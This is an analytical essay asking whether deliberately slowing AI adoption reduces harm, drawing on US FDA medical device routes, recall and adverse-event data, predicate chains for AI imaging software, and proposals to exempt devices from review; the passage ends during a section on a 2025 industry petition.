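# Does Deliberately Slowing AI Adoption Reduce Harm? The Evidence from Medical Devices

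## Adoption friction and how medical devices reach the market

Adoption friction is a hurdle deliberately placed between a finished system and its use, such as a required review, a trial, or a release that starts with a few users and expands in stages. Some people want more of it for artificial intelligence (AI) because a delay gives time to find a system's failures before they hurt anyone. Others reply that delaying a useful system hurts the people it would have helped, and that some failures only show up in use. Part of this dispute is about values, but much of it is about whether products that faced higher hurdles in fact went on to do less harm, and what people lost by waiting for them.

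Most kinds of AI product are too new to show whether deliberately slowing adoption reduces harm, but medical devices have a longer history. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets devices onto the market by several routes, some far more demanding than others, and has collected records of recalls and injuries for decades. More than a thousand AI products have already gone through this system, most of them programs that help to read medical scans.

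Friction can act at three points. Premarket review keeps a product off the market until a regulator allows its sale. A staged or supervised rollout limits a product's reach after release. For example, a hospital might run a new scan-reading program in one department, with a radiologist checking every result, before extending it to the rest. Prompts that make a user pause act each time someone uses the system. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes an experiment in which Renée Richardson Gosline and a team at the consulting firm Accenture gave employees a writing tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. A medium level of friction led them to check the text more closely without slowing them much. The evidence from medical devices mainly concerns premarket review and offers little insight into such prompts.

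### The routes to market

Congress first gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976. That authority covers software that meets the legal definition of a device, but much health software does not. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the software that the 21st Century Cures Act removed from the definition: programs for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records, along with some that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA does not review AI products in these categories before they reach the market.

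Every medical device falls into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). Makers in every class must meet "general controls", which include registering with the FDA, listing their devices, following quality rules in design and manufacture, and reporting injuries and malfunctions. The classes differ mostly in what a maker has to show before the first sale.

The maker of an exempt Class I device, such as a tongue depressor, can start selling once it meets the general controls, without having to show anything in advance. These devices are the zero point on the scale of adoption friction, since the remaining duties apply only once the product is in use.

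Class II devices and non-exempt Class I devices usually take the 510(k) route to market, named after a section of US food and drug law. The maker argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024), the FDA asks whether the two devices have the same intended use, then whether they have the same technological characteristics, which cover design, materials, energy use and principles of operation. A technical difference is acceptable if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Makers can cite more than one predicate, and the average submission cites 2.6.

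To get a device cleared through 510(k), the maker has to show that it is similar to an older product, called a predicate. The maker does not have to show that patients do better with the device than without it, and the FDA does not always ask for clinical data. Congress let devices already on sale before the 1976 law stay on the market and serve as the first predicates. Of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has cleared or approved since then, about 99% came through 510(k). A long-standing criticism is that similarity to a predicate is only as reassuring as the predicate's own safety record, and makers have been able to cite predicates with questionable records.

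If the FDA found a device with no plausible predicate "not substantially equivalent", the device used to fall automatically into Class III and face the heaviest review, however low its actual risk. Aboy and colleagues point out that this gave makers good reason to describe a new device as much the same as an old one, and to be wary of changing too much.

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to deal with this for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. The applicant must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in Class I or Class II, decides whether the type needs "special controls" in addition to general controls, and creates a new product code for it. Later makers can then use the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions. Hardly any makers used the route for the first fifteen years, partly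 because they first had to file a 510(k) and have it rejected. Since 2012 they have been able to apply directly.

Apple's heart-rhythm software for its watch, for example, went through De Novo because the available predicates were all prescription-only and Apple wanted to sell to anyone. By the time Aboy and colleagues counted, five 510(k) clearances had followed in the same category, three for Apple and one each for Samsung and Fitbit. They compare the pattern to generic drugs, except that the first maker gets no period of exclusive sales in return for its evidence. The first product of a type therefore faces much more friction than the products that follow it.

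Premarket approval (PMA) is the slowest route, and the FDA uses it mainly for Class III devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence, often from trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. Showing that it is equivalent to an older product is not enough. Changes after approval generally need a further submission. The FDA takes an average of 399 days to decide on a PMA and 150 days on a 510(k), but the full difference is larger because these figures exclude the time spent gathering evidence.

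### Where AI devices fall

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,614 entries from September 1995 to June 2026 in the FDA's published list of authorized AI devices. The table compares these with Aboy and colleagues' yearly averages since 2017 for devices of every kind.

| Route | AI authorizations, 1995 to June 2026 | Share of AI authorizations | All devices, average per year since 2017 | Share of all devices |
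|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% | 2,929 | 98.0% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | 26 | 0.9% |
| PMA | 21 | 1.3% | 34 | 1.1% |

AI devices have, if anything, used De Novo more often than other devices, as one would expect of a newer technology, so they have not had an unusually easy path to market. But the share taking either of the more demanding routes fell from 11 of 42 authorizations before 2016 to 28 of 977 since the start of 2023, while total authorizations per year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. As predicates accumulate, 510(k)s become easier to file. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan. By mid-2026 it had issued another 85 clearances, to 27 groups of companies, under the product code created by that grant.

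Muehlematter and colleagues, cited by Alshahrani, traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that a substantial proportion led back to devices with no AI. Equivalence to such a device seems to establish little about a trained model's error rate in a new hospital.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device on the market by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This search would miss tests that a company ran on stored scans and submitted to the FDA without publishing, so the other devices may still have been tested. The results suggest, though, that the usual route to market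 rarely pushes makers to find out whether patients benefit.

The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and says that it is not exhaustive. Successive versions of one product appear as separate entries, and Alshahrani's 1,614 authorizations cover 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, not stand-alone programs. As of September 2026, the list included no devices that use generative AI, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

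In three decades, the FDA has granted only 61 AI authorizations outside 510(k), too few to say much about how AI device failure rates differ by route. Comparisons of strict and light review therefore have to draw on medical devices of all kinds. The AI record is more useful for comparing well-tested products with poorly tested ones within the same route.

### What a recall is

The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as any correction or removal that a company carries out because a device has a problem that breaks FDA law. A removal takes the device away, while a correction deals with it where it is, for example through an inspection, a repair, a change of settings or a new label. A software update to an AI product can therefore be a recall, even if the hospital never stops using the program. When the violation is too minor for the FDA to take legal action, the FDA's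 *Recalls Background and Definitions* calls the company's action a market withdrawal, and it isn't counted as a recall.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by seriousness, numbered in the opposite order to device classes, where Class III is the highest risk. A Class I recall is the most serious and means there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death. A Class II recall means the product may cause temporary or reversible problems, or has a slight chance of causing serious ones. A Class III recall means the product is unlikely to harm anyone.

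Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because each one records a company's decision, even though they are public, dated and graded. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, manufacturers usually conduct recalls voluntarily and the agency rarely orders one. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, a critical report from a Washington think tank, counts the agency's reluctance to order recalls among its failings and adds that oversight relies on passive reporting that manufacturers control. The report draws on the work of the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. A company must tell the FDA when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, but someone at the company first has to notice the problem and decide to act on it.

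Recall counts can reflect how closely makers check their products as well as how safe the products are. A recall counts as one whether it covers a single production lot or an entire product line. A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that the device harmed anyone, since a company can recall a device over a defect that never reached a patient.

### Adverse event reports and MAUDE

The other main record is adverse event reports, which cover malfunctions and harms that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must file them. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, lists a US deadline of 30 calendar days for deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and a European deadline of ten days for incidents that led to a death. For some high-risk events the US limit is five working days. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients, and according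 to Regulatory Focus, a trade publication, manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports.

For most of the relevant period, reports of problems with medical devices went into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for all the products it regulates, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE in May. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch leaves the reporting requirements unchanged. Nearly all the research on device harms relies on MAUDE, and the weaknesses described below come from how people file reports, which a new database does not change.

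MAUDE's most basic weakness is that it records reports but not how many devices are in use. Forty reports about a device used in ten hospitals look the same as forty about a device used in a thousand. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a procedure that treats high blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidney, therefore cannot give a complication rate or determine which maker's device is safer, because the number of procedures is unknown. The study also notes that publicity can prompt reports, that two reports may describe one event, and that a report does not establish that the device was the cause.

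Many reports also come late. Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues examined first reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* lists 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1%, or about 400,000 reports, later than that. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so it is unknown whether they were on time.

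Late reporting makes it harder to compare routes to market because it is more common for some device classes than others. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 22.4% of Class III reports with usable dates were late, compared with 6.9% of Class I reports. A count taken at any one time will therefore tend to miss more of the harm from the riskiest devices, which also went through the strictest review. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to device class itself, because three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports.

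Some reports reach the FDA but say very little. For years the agency let some makers send quarterly summary spreadsheets instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that more than a million reports had built up over about 15 years in a database open only to the agency, and that makers had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The FDA announced the end of the programme in 2019. In November 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), written for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reported on a new study in *The BMJ*, which found that summary reporting had continued and grown under exemptions that the FDA never made public.

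The researchers found that 57% of the summary reports described an event "without identified device or use problem", and that in 38% the maker entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11%, the maker marked a report covering several events as covering one. A count of events in the database would therefore be too low, by nearly 12,000 according to the text of Kenner's story and by "at least 12,000" according to the line under its headline.

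An error of 12,000 is small compared with the more than four million reports in Everhart's sample, and it would not change many conclusions by itself. The 57% is more damaging because investigators can correct a miscounted total, but if a report names no problem with the device or its use, they can't tell from it what went wrong or whether a stricter review would have caught it.

Reports on AI devices are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to collect them across several regulators. Device naming systems have no codes specific to AI, so the researchers had to screen much of the material by hand. They also tried automated language processing, but it was too inaccurate. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the MAUDE reports on AI devices that the FDA authorized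 between 2010 and 2023 and found the existing system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

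## The case for slower and stricter review

When reports of harm arrive late and often don't identify a problem, a bad device can stay in use for years before anyone can prove it is bad. This is one reason for more checks before a device goes on sale. Users also can't easily do the checks themselves. A radiologist can't tell how many cancers a scan-reading program misses from a few weeks of use, and a patient can't easily return an implant.

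Joseph Ross, a physician at Yale, and Sanket Dhruva, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, are among the most persistent advocates of stricter review. Both have spent years studying what happens to devices after the FDA allows them on the market. Joshua Sharfstein, once the FDA's second-ranking official, and Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins who studies medical AI, broadly agree with them.

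### Four ways review could reduce harm

The most obvious way stricter review could reduce harm is by screening out bad products. If screening works, regulators should refuse some products, and those products should do worse than the accepted ones in places that allow both. Among products of similar risk, those that passed the stricter review should have fewer recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes an analysis of seven premarket approval applications that the FDA turned down between 2002 and 2007 for reasons such as flawed trials and missing clinical data. Europe had allowed five of the seven devices onto its market. So the FDA does screen, but finding out whether those refusals prevented harm would require following the European patients who received the five devices.

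Review may also deter firms from submitting weak products. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drug makers, emphasizes that officials who can refuse a product affect what companies do long before they apply. Recall counts don't measure this deterrence, because a company can't recall something it never sold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, in 2015 the FDA approved 98% of the PMAs it accepted for review and found 85% of 510(k) devices substantially equivalent. A 98% approval rate could mean that the review is a formality, or that it is demanding enough for companies to apply only when they expect to pass. A change in the rules would be more informative, because if strict requirements deter weak products, submissions should fall when requirements tighten, and fall most among companies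 with the poorest evidence. But some of the missing products would probably have been good, and a count of submissions can't distinguish them from the weak ones.

Advocates' strongest argument for slower and stricter review is that it can produce better evidence. A single hospital can't make a manufacturer run a trial, and few hospitals would pay for one themselves, because every other hospital could use the results for free. Manufacturers have little reason to run trials voluntarily, since trials cost money and can produce unfavorable results. A regulator can require a trial before the manufacturer sells the device to anyone. If such requirements work, devices that go through the slower routes should have more and better studies behind them.

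They do have more, as the rules for each route would suggest. But Dhruva's own work gives reason to doubt the quality of the studies. He, Lisa Bero and Rita Redberg examined 123 studies behind 78 cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2000 and 2007. According to a summary by Kramer and colleagues, only 27% of the studies were randomized, and 88% of the main outcomes were surrogates, such as whether a doctor had to treat the same stretch of artery again, rather than final outcomes such as death.

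The fast route produces even less evidence. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author of the study that found only three AI devices had outcome studies, told AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*: "We expected the evidence base to be thin. We did not expect three." Cardiovascular Business' *Why are cardiovascular devices involved in so many recalls?* reports on a study by Kushal Kadakia of Harvard and others, which found that the makers of many recalled heart devices had never submitted clinical data. This suggests a link between missing data and recalls, but most devices that were not recalled had no clinical data either. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which Dai co-wrote, makes the comparison more directly for AI devices.

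Review can also give users grounds for trust. Doctors who can't check new products may avoid good ones along with bad ones, so slower approval could in principle lead to faster use. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) attributes hospitals' slow uptake of AI programs partly to worries about safety and effectiveness. If trust matters, doctors should adopt well-reviewed products sooner than poorly reviewed ones, and uptake should drop after a scandal. Recall data would not capture these effects. But trust does harm when the review doesn't justify it, and critics' main complaint about 510(k) is that people take a clearance to mean more than it does.

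### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to assess the 510(k) route. The committee's 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that 510(k) is generally not a test of safety and effectiveness, and that it can't become one as long as the standard is equivalence to an earlier device. Regulators had never systematically assessed many of the devices originally used for comparison. The committee recommended replacing the route with a new system covering devices both before and after sale. It found the available data too poor to judge whether cleared devices were dangerous.

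The FDA kept the 510(k) route. Its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* maintains that "the principles of safety and effectiveness underlie" the agency's review of every device. Both sides are right in a sense, since FDA reviewers do ask whether a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate.

Sometimes, though, nobody knows much about the predicate. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) examines the 11 meshes that each have more than 100 descendants among later devices. Two were on sale before the 1976 law. For six more, the FDA's database has no summary of the evidence. The makers of the other three mention bench tests without giving details and present no clinical data. Because a clearance doesn't expire, such a mesh can serve as a predicate for decades.

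### Devices cleared against recalled predicates

The law does little to stop a maker from citing a predicate with a bad record. It rules out devices that the FDA itself has taken off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so a recalled device usually remains a legal predicate.

Kadakia, Dhruva, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, tried to measure the consequences. They began with all 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 later served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices cleared against a predicate with a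 Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as the descendants of a matched set of predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The researchers concluded that "safeguards for the 510(k) pathway are needed."

Even the low end of that interval is a large effect, but it applies to a rare event. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% across all 510(k) devices. Reviewers can't object to a predicate's recall before it happens, but FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say* reports that in many cases the recall was already known and unresolved when the FDA cleared the new device.

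In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a 510(k) submission were associated with a later recall. They used a program to extract the predicates from public documents for 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, then estimated how the chance of a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020 varied with each feature. Makers recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3-percentage-point higher chance of recall. Citing more predicates was also associated with a higher chance, but by only 1.25 points for each standard deviation.

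Only 0.8% of the devices, around 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. That is a good reason to review those 280 submissions more closely, but it can't explain why devices in general fail. In *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (Medical Xpress, 2023), Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, said that the 510(k) route "energizes innovation and competition" and needs more guidance on certain submissions. MedTech Dive compared the two studies and noted that Everhart's group was more cautious about what regulators should do.

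In the Everhart results, devices citing older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because there had been more time to find those predicates' faults. This was awkward for the FDA, which in 2018 had proposed pushing makers towards newer predicates on the theory that they should compare new devices with modern technology. By 2023 the agency had moved away from judging predicates by age, accepting that an older implant may have a long safety record and that recent software may have better security. AI devices tend to have young predicates. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median age of 2.2 years for those cited in 2024.

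### How far a device can drift

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. Almarie's group found much the same for devices cleared in 2024. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in a chain of predicates. Muehlematter's group considered this a safety concern, but also found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components.

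One short chain starts with a program for breast scans and ends with one for heart disease. Its documents are public, and the software consultancy Innolitics reproduces those for the two later devices. In each case the maker used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how much the program helped doctors. AUC is the chance that a reader ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

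| Device | Route and year | Images | Condition | Gain in readers' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | De Novo, 2017 | Breast MRI | Breast cancer | +0.049 |
| Koios DS for Breast | 510(k), 2019 | Breast ultrasound | Breast cancer | +0.037 |
| EchoGo Pro | 510(k), 2020 | Heart ultrasound under stress | Narrowed coronary arteries | +0.054 |

QuantX's maker tested its program with 19 readers and 111 cases. Koios then named QuantX as its main predicate, even though its own program read a different kind of image. Koios argued that both programs belonged to the same FDA device type, software for characterizing lesions suspicious for cancer. It wrote that it "cannot speculate as to the underlying architecture" of QuantX's algorithms, which QuantX's maker had not disclosed. Koios showed equivalence by running a similar study, with 15 readers and 900 cases.

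Ultromics named Koios's breast program as the predicate for EchoGo Pro, its heart program. It argued that both use machine learning to turn features of ultrasound images into a category that helps a doctor make a diagnosis. On that description, the intended use is the same, and the change from breast lesions to blocked arteries is one of the "minor differences in indications". The FDA agreed, and the heart program entered the market under a category for suspected cancer. According to Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro*, part of the evidence was that EchoGo Pro's AUC of 0.927 was higher than the breast program's 0.882. These scores are for different diseases in different patients, so comparing them establishes very little about safety.

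Ultromics did, however, run its own reader study on heart patients, because the FDA's special controls for this category require every maker to show that its program improves readers' performance. The study was probably small. The program caught 84% of patients with the disease, with a confidence interval from 74% to 95%, which implies only about 45 such patients. Still, that study protects heart patients, while the comparison with a breast program adds almost nothing. This supports the Institute of Medicine's point about equivalence, and it also shows that a fast route can require real evidence if the regulator writes that requirement into the category. The surgical meshes had no such requirement to make up for weak predicates.

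Youssef and colleagues, who traced 98 AI imaging programs cleared by October 2023, found a second chain of this kind. It runs from a program for bone fractures to one for breast cancer on mammograms, and then to one for prostate cancer. They found no such mismatch among the 67 triage programs, which move urgent scans up the queue, so drift seems to be a problem of particular categories.

### When the new device does not share the fault

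Defenders of the fast route have a good reply to the recall studies. A company may recall a predicate because of a contaminated batch or a misprinted label, and a new device from another factory would not inherit either problem. An analysis published by the National Academies attributes 28.8% of 510(k) recalls to manufacturing errors and 28.4% to design. Another analysis, cited by Kramer and colleagues, attributes about half of all recalls to design. By either estimate, a large share of recalls come from faults that a similar device would not necessarily have.

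Design may account for a larger share of serious recalls than of recalls overall. Among high-risk PMA devices, *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* attributes 29% of all recalls to design but 53.5% of Class I recalls, the kind Kadakia and colleagues counted. That sample included just 43 Class I recalls, and PMA devices don't descend from predicates, so this is only indirect evidence about 510(k).

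Descendants of recalled predicates have several times as many recalls as other devices, which one would not expect if their faults were usually unrelated to the predicates' faults. Shared design is one possible reason, but there are others. A maker often cites its own earlier model, as Koios did with its second predicate, and a company with poor quality control may have to recall both. Some types of device, such as infusion pumps and defibrillators, also have frequent recalls whatever their ancestry. Matching the controls should remove some of this distortion, but it is hard to match on how careful a company is. If careless makers are the cause, banning recalled predicates would change which predicates makers cite but leave the devices much the same.

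The FDA has taken a middle position. Its draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), advises makers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls in particular. In its example of a catheter whose tip breaks, a recall counts as design-related if the cause was an unsuitable material, but not necessarily if it was a manufacturing error. If no better predicate exists, the maker should explain how the new device deals with the known problem. Asking for that explanation seems right, and it costs little compared with a trial. But the advice isn't binding, and as of March 2026 the FDA still described it as a draft.

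## The case for faster release

Steering device makers away from faulty predicates causes little delay. The stronger measures that advocates of strict review favor, such as trials before sale, take much longer, and patients go without the product in the meantime. Some economists think the delay does more harm than the review prevents.

The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument about drugs in 1973. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress began requiring makers to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that new drugs then reached the market at less than half the earlier rate, with little sign that the missing ones were the useless ones. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding bad ones. Other economists pointed out that new drugs also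 became scarcer in Britain, where the 1962 law didn't apply, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, extends the argument to devices in *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He argues that letting more drugs and devices onto the market would save lives overall, even if the average product became less safe.

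Tabarrok also thinks the 510(k) route makes devices worse. A maker that adopts the latest technology risks losing its claim of substantial equivalence, so it sticks to older designs that may be more dangerous and cost more to build. The Institute of Medicine made the same complaint about equivalence, but its committee wanted to replace 510(k) with a better review, while he wants the FDA to move many more types of device into lower classes.

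### Two kinds of error

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a bad product or by holding back a good one. When it approves a bad one, the victims can be identified, so reporters can interview them, lawyers can represent them, and a congressional committee can ask officials why they approved the product.

Delaying a good product also harms people, through the diseases they already have. If a scan-reading program would have caught 50 more early cancers in the year its maker spent preparing a submission, those 50 patients would look like anyone else with a late diagnosis, and neither they nor their doctors would know that the program would have helped. Tabarrok calls this the "invisible graveyard". Officials who are blamed for approving a bad product but not for delaying a good one will tend to be too cautious, even if they want only what is best for patients.

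This argument describes the incentives around drugs well, but it fits devices less well. Many injury reports are so late and vague that even the supposedly visible error, approving a bad device, can stay hidden for years. The argument fits diagnostic software worst, because a cancer missed by a bad program looks much like one missed by a radiologist. If nobody sees either error, officials have less reason to fear approving a bad program, and we can't tell from this argument whether they will be too cautious or too lenient.

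### How many bad approvals to accept

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues Leah Isakov and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate the right balance for drugs in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). A drug trial ends with a score for how much better the treated patients did, and the regulator approves the drug if the score clears a bar. Luck will carry some useless drugs over it. The conventional bar lets through 2.5% of them. A lower bar lets through more useless drugs but turns away fewer good ones. Leaving aside the patients in the trial itself, the expected harm is:

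expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × false approval rate × harm of approving a useless drug) + (chance it works × false rejection rate × harm of withholding a working drug)

They estimated the harm of a useless drug from its side effects, and the harm of withholding a working one from national figures on the death and disability that each disease causes. They then looked for the standard of evidence and the trial size that gave the lowest total harm.

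A hypothetical trial shows why a disease's severity matters so much. Suppose the trial detects a working drug 90% of the time under a standard that approves 2.5% of useless drugs. If the regulator loosens the standard so that 25% of useless drugs are approved, the same trial misses about 0.5% of working drugs instead of 10%. The false approval rate rises by 22.5 points and the false rejection rate falls by 9.5. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the looser standard does less harm whenever withholding a working drug is more than about 2.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. That could easily be true for a disease that kills most patients within a year or so.

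Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found that the best approval threshold for pancreatic cancer drugs would let through roughly a quarter of the ineffective ones, about ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold would let through a little over 1%, so the usual standard was too lax. The calculation therefore supports faster approval for some diseases and slower approval for others.

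The calculation is hard to apply to most devices, because a 510(k) submission often includes no clinical trial, so there is no false approval rate to adjust. But as in the calculation, the harm from waiting depends on what patients get in the meantime. Without a scan-reading program, one hospital might have a radiologist read the scan within the hour, while another might have nobody to read it until morning. The case for faster release is much stronger at the second hospital, though the same clearance covers both.

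### Liability instead of review

People who want less review usually propose replacing it, most often with liability for harm backed by published standards. A firm could sell its product without asking permission, but would have to pay damages if the product injured someone. Since the firm knows the product better than any reviewer, the threat of damages should make it test before selling and keep monitoring afterwards. Buyers and courts can use the standards to judge what a careful firm would have done. AdvaMed (2026), the largest association of device makers, proposes something close to this for dental cement. The FDA would no longer require a 510(k), but makers would have to meet international standards and follow the usual design rules.

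The main evidence is a study by the economist Parker Rogers of device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarizes it in a research brief. Rogers argues that the threat of lawsuits does more for safety than FDA review does.

How far review and liability are alternatives depends on the law. PMA approval shields a maker from many lawsuits under state law, so review partly replaces liability for the riskiest devices. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker part that had come through 510(k), so makers of most reviewed devices already face both. That ruling conflicts with Tabarrok's claim that most Class II devices have similar protection.

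The standard objection to relying on liability is that firms can go bankrupt. A firm with $5 million in assets can't pay more than $5 million, so it has little reason to guard against a failure that would cost patients $50 million. Rogers accepts this objection and found that safety improved most among larger firms, which have more to lose. Lawmakers could require small firms to carry insurance, but an insurer would want to check the product before covering it, which would be a private form of premarket review.

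Diagnostic software raises a second difficulty, because patients can sue only over harm that someone has noticed and traced to the product. A tumor that a program misses may be found years later, and the radiologist will have signed the report.

### The 2021 proposal

On January 15, 2021, five days before the first Trump administration ended, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed permanently exempting 84 types of device from 510(k), including AI programs for triage and for finding fractures and suspected cancers. It exempted seven types of medical glove immediately.

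HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) argues that review costs money and keeps new firms out, and that this barrier is unjustified if it doesn't make patients safer. Established firms, it adds, may like review because it keeps competitors out. The FDA had relaxed its rules for many devices during the pandemic, so HHS could compare reports from before and after the change. It counted the reports in MAUDE from November 2010 to November 2020 for each of 184 device types that normally needed a 510(k). Thirty-five types had no reports at all, including the AI categories for triage, fractures and suspected cancer. HHS concluded that 510(k) review was "no longer necessary" to assure the safety and effectiveness of the devices on its list.

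The zero counts for AI software meant very little. The suspected-cancer category began with QuantX in 2017 and the triage category with stroke-alert software in 2018, so a ten-year search covered only about three years of sales by a few firms. HHS itself acknowledged that MAUDE can't show how often a device fails. The before-and-after comparison was also weak. The relaxed rules for ventilators, for example, covered limited changes to products the FDA had already cleared, so the later period doesn't show what happens without review.

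Under the Biden administration, HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021. They had found no evidence that anyone had consulted the FDA about the proposal or even told the agency of it. For 50 of the device types, HHS had relied only on an absence of reported deaths, and one of those types had 52 reports of injuries. They added that a wrong reading from an eye-pressure gauge or a seizure monitor can lead a doctor to make a bad decision without producing a report. They also said the gloves should go back under review.

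The FDA normally asks four questions before it exempts a Class II device. Does the type have a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks? Is it well understood what makes it safe and effective? If a change made the device worse, would users notice before it hurt anyone, or would the added risk be small? Would changes be likely to put the device in a different class? HHS had asked none of these questions. The third is the hardest for AI, since a radiologist can't tell that a new version misses slightly more tumors.

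Many makers of the listed devices opposed the proposal, even though it would have saved them money. Pear Therapeutics, which made treatment apps, said the proposal "endangers public health", according to MedTech Dive. The opponents may have been right, but HHS's theory also predicts that firms already on the market will defend a barrier that keeps competitors out.

AdvaMed's position in 2026 shows how hard the two motives are to separate. In February, the FDA asked for comments on *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2026), a new list of Class II devices to exempt. AdvaMed supported most of the list, saying the exemptions would let the FDA and industry concentrate on riskier products. But it asked the agency to keep reviewing compression sleeves, which help prevent blood clots. It warned that exempting them would lead to poor-quality sleeves that harm patients, and would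 put US manufacturers at a disadvantage.

### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose programs read chest X-rays and brain scans, made a more careful attempt in October 2025, when it asked the FDA for a partial exemption for detection, diagnosis and triage software in radiology. According to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, these categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices. Under the proposal, a company with at least one relevant earlier clearance could sell further products without a new 510(k), but it would have to monitor each product after release and sell only to sites that trained their users.

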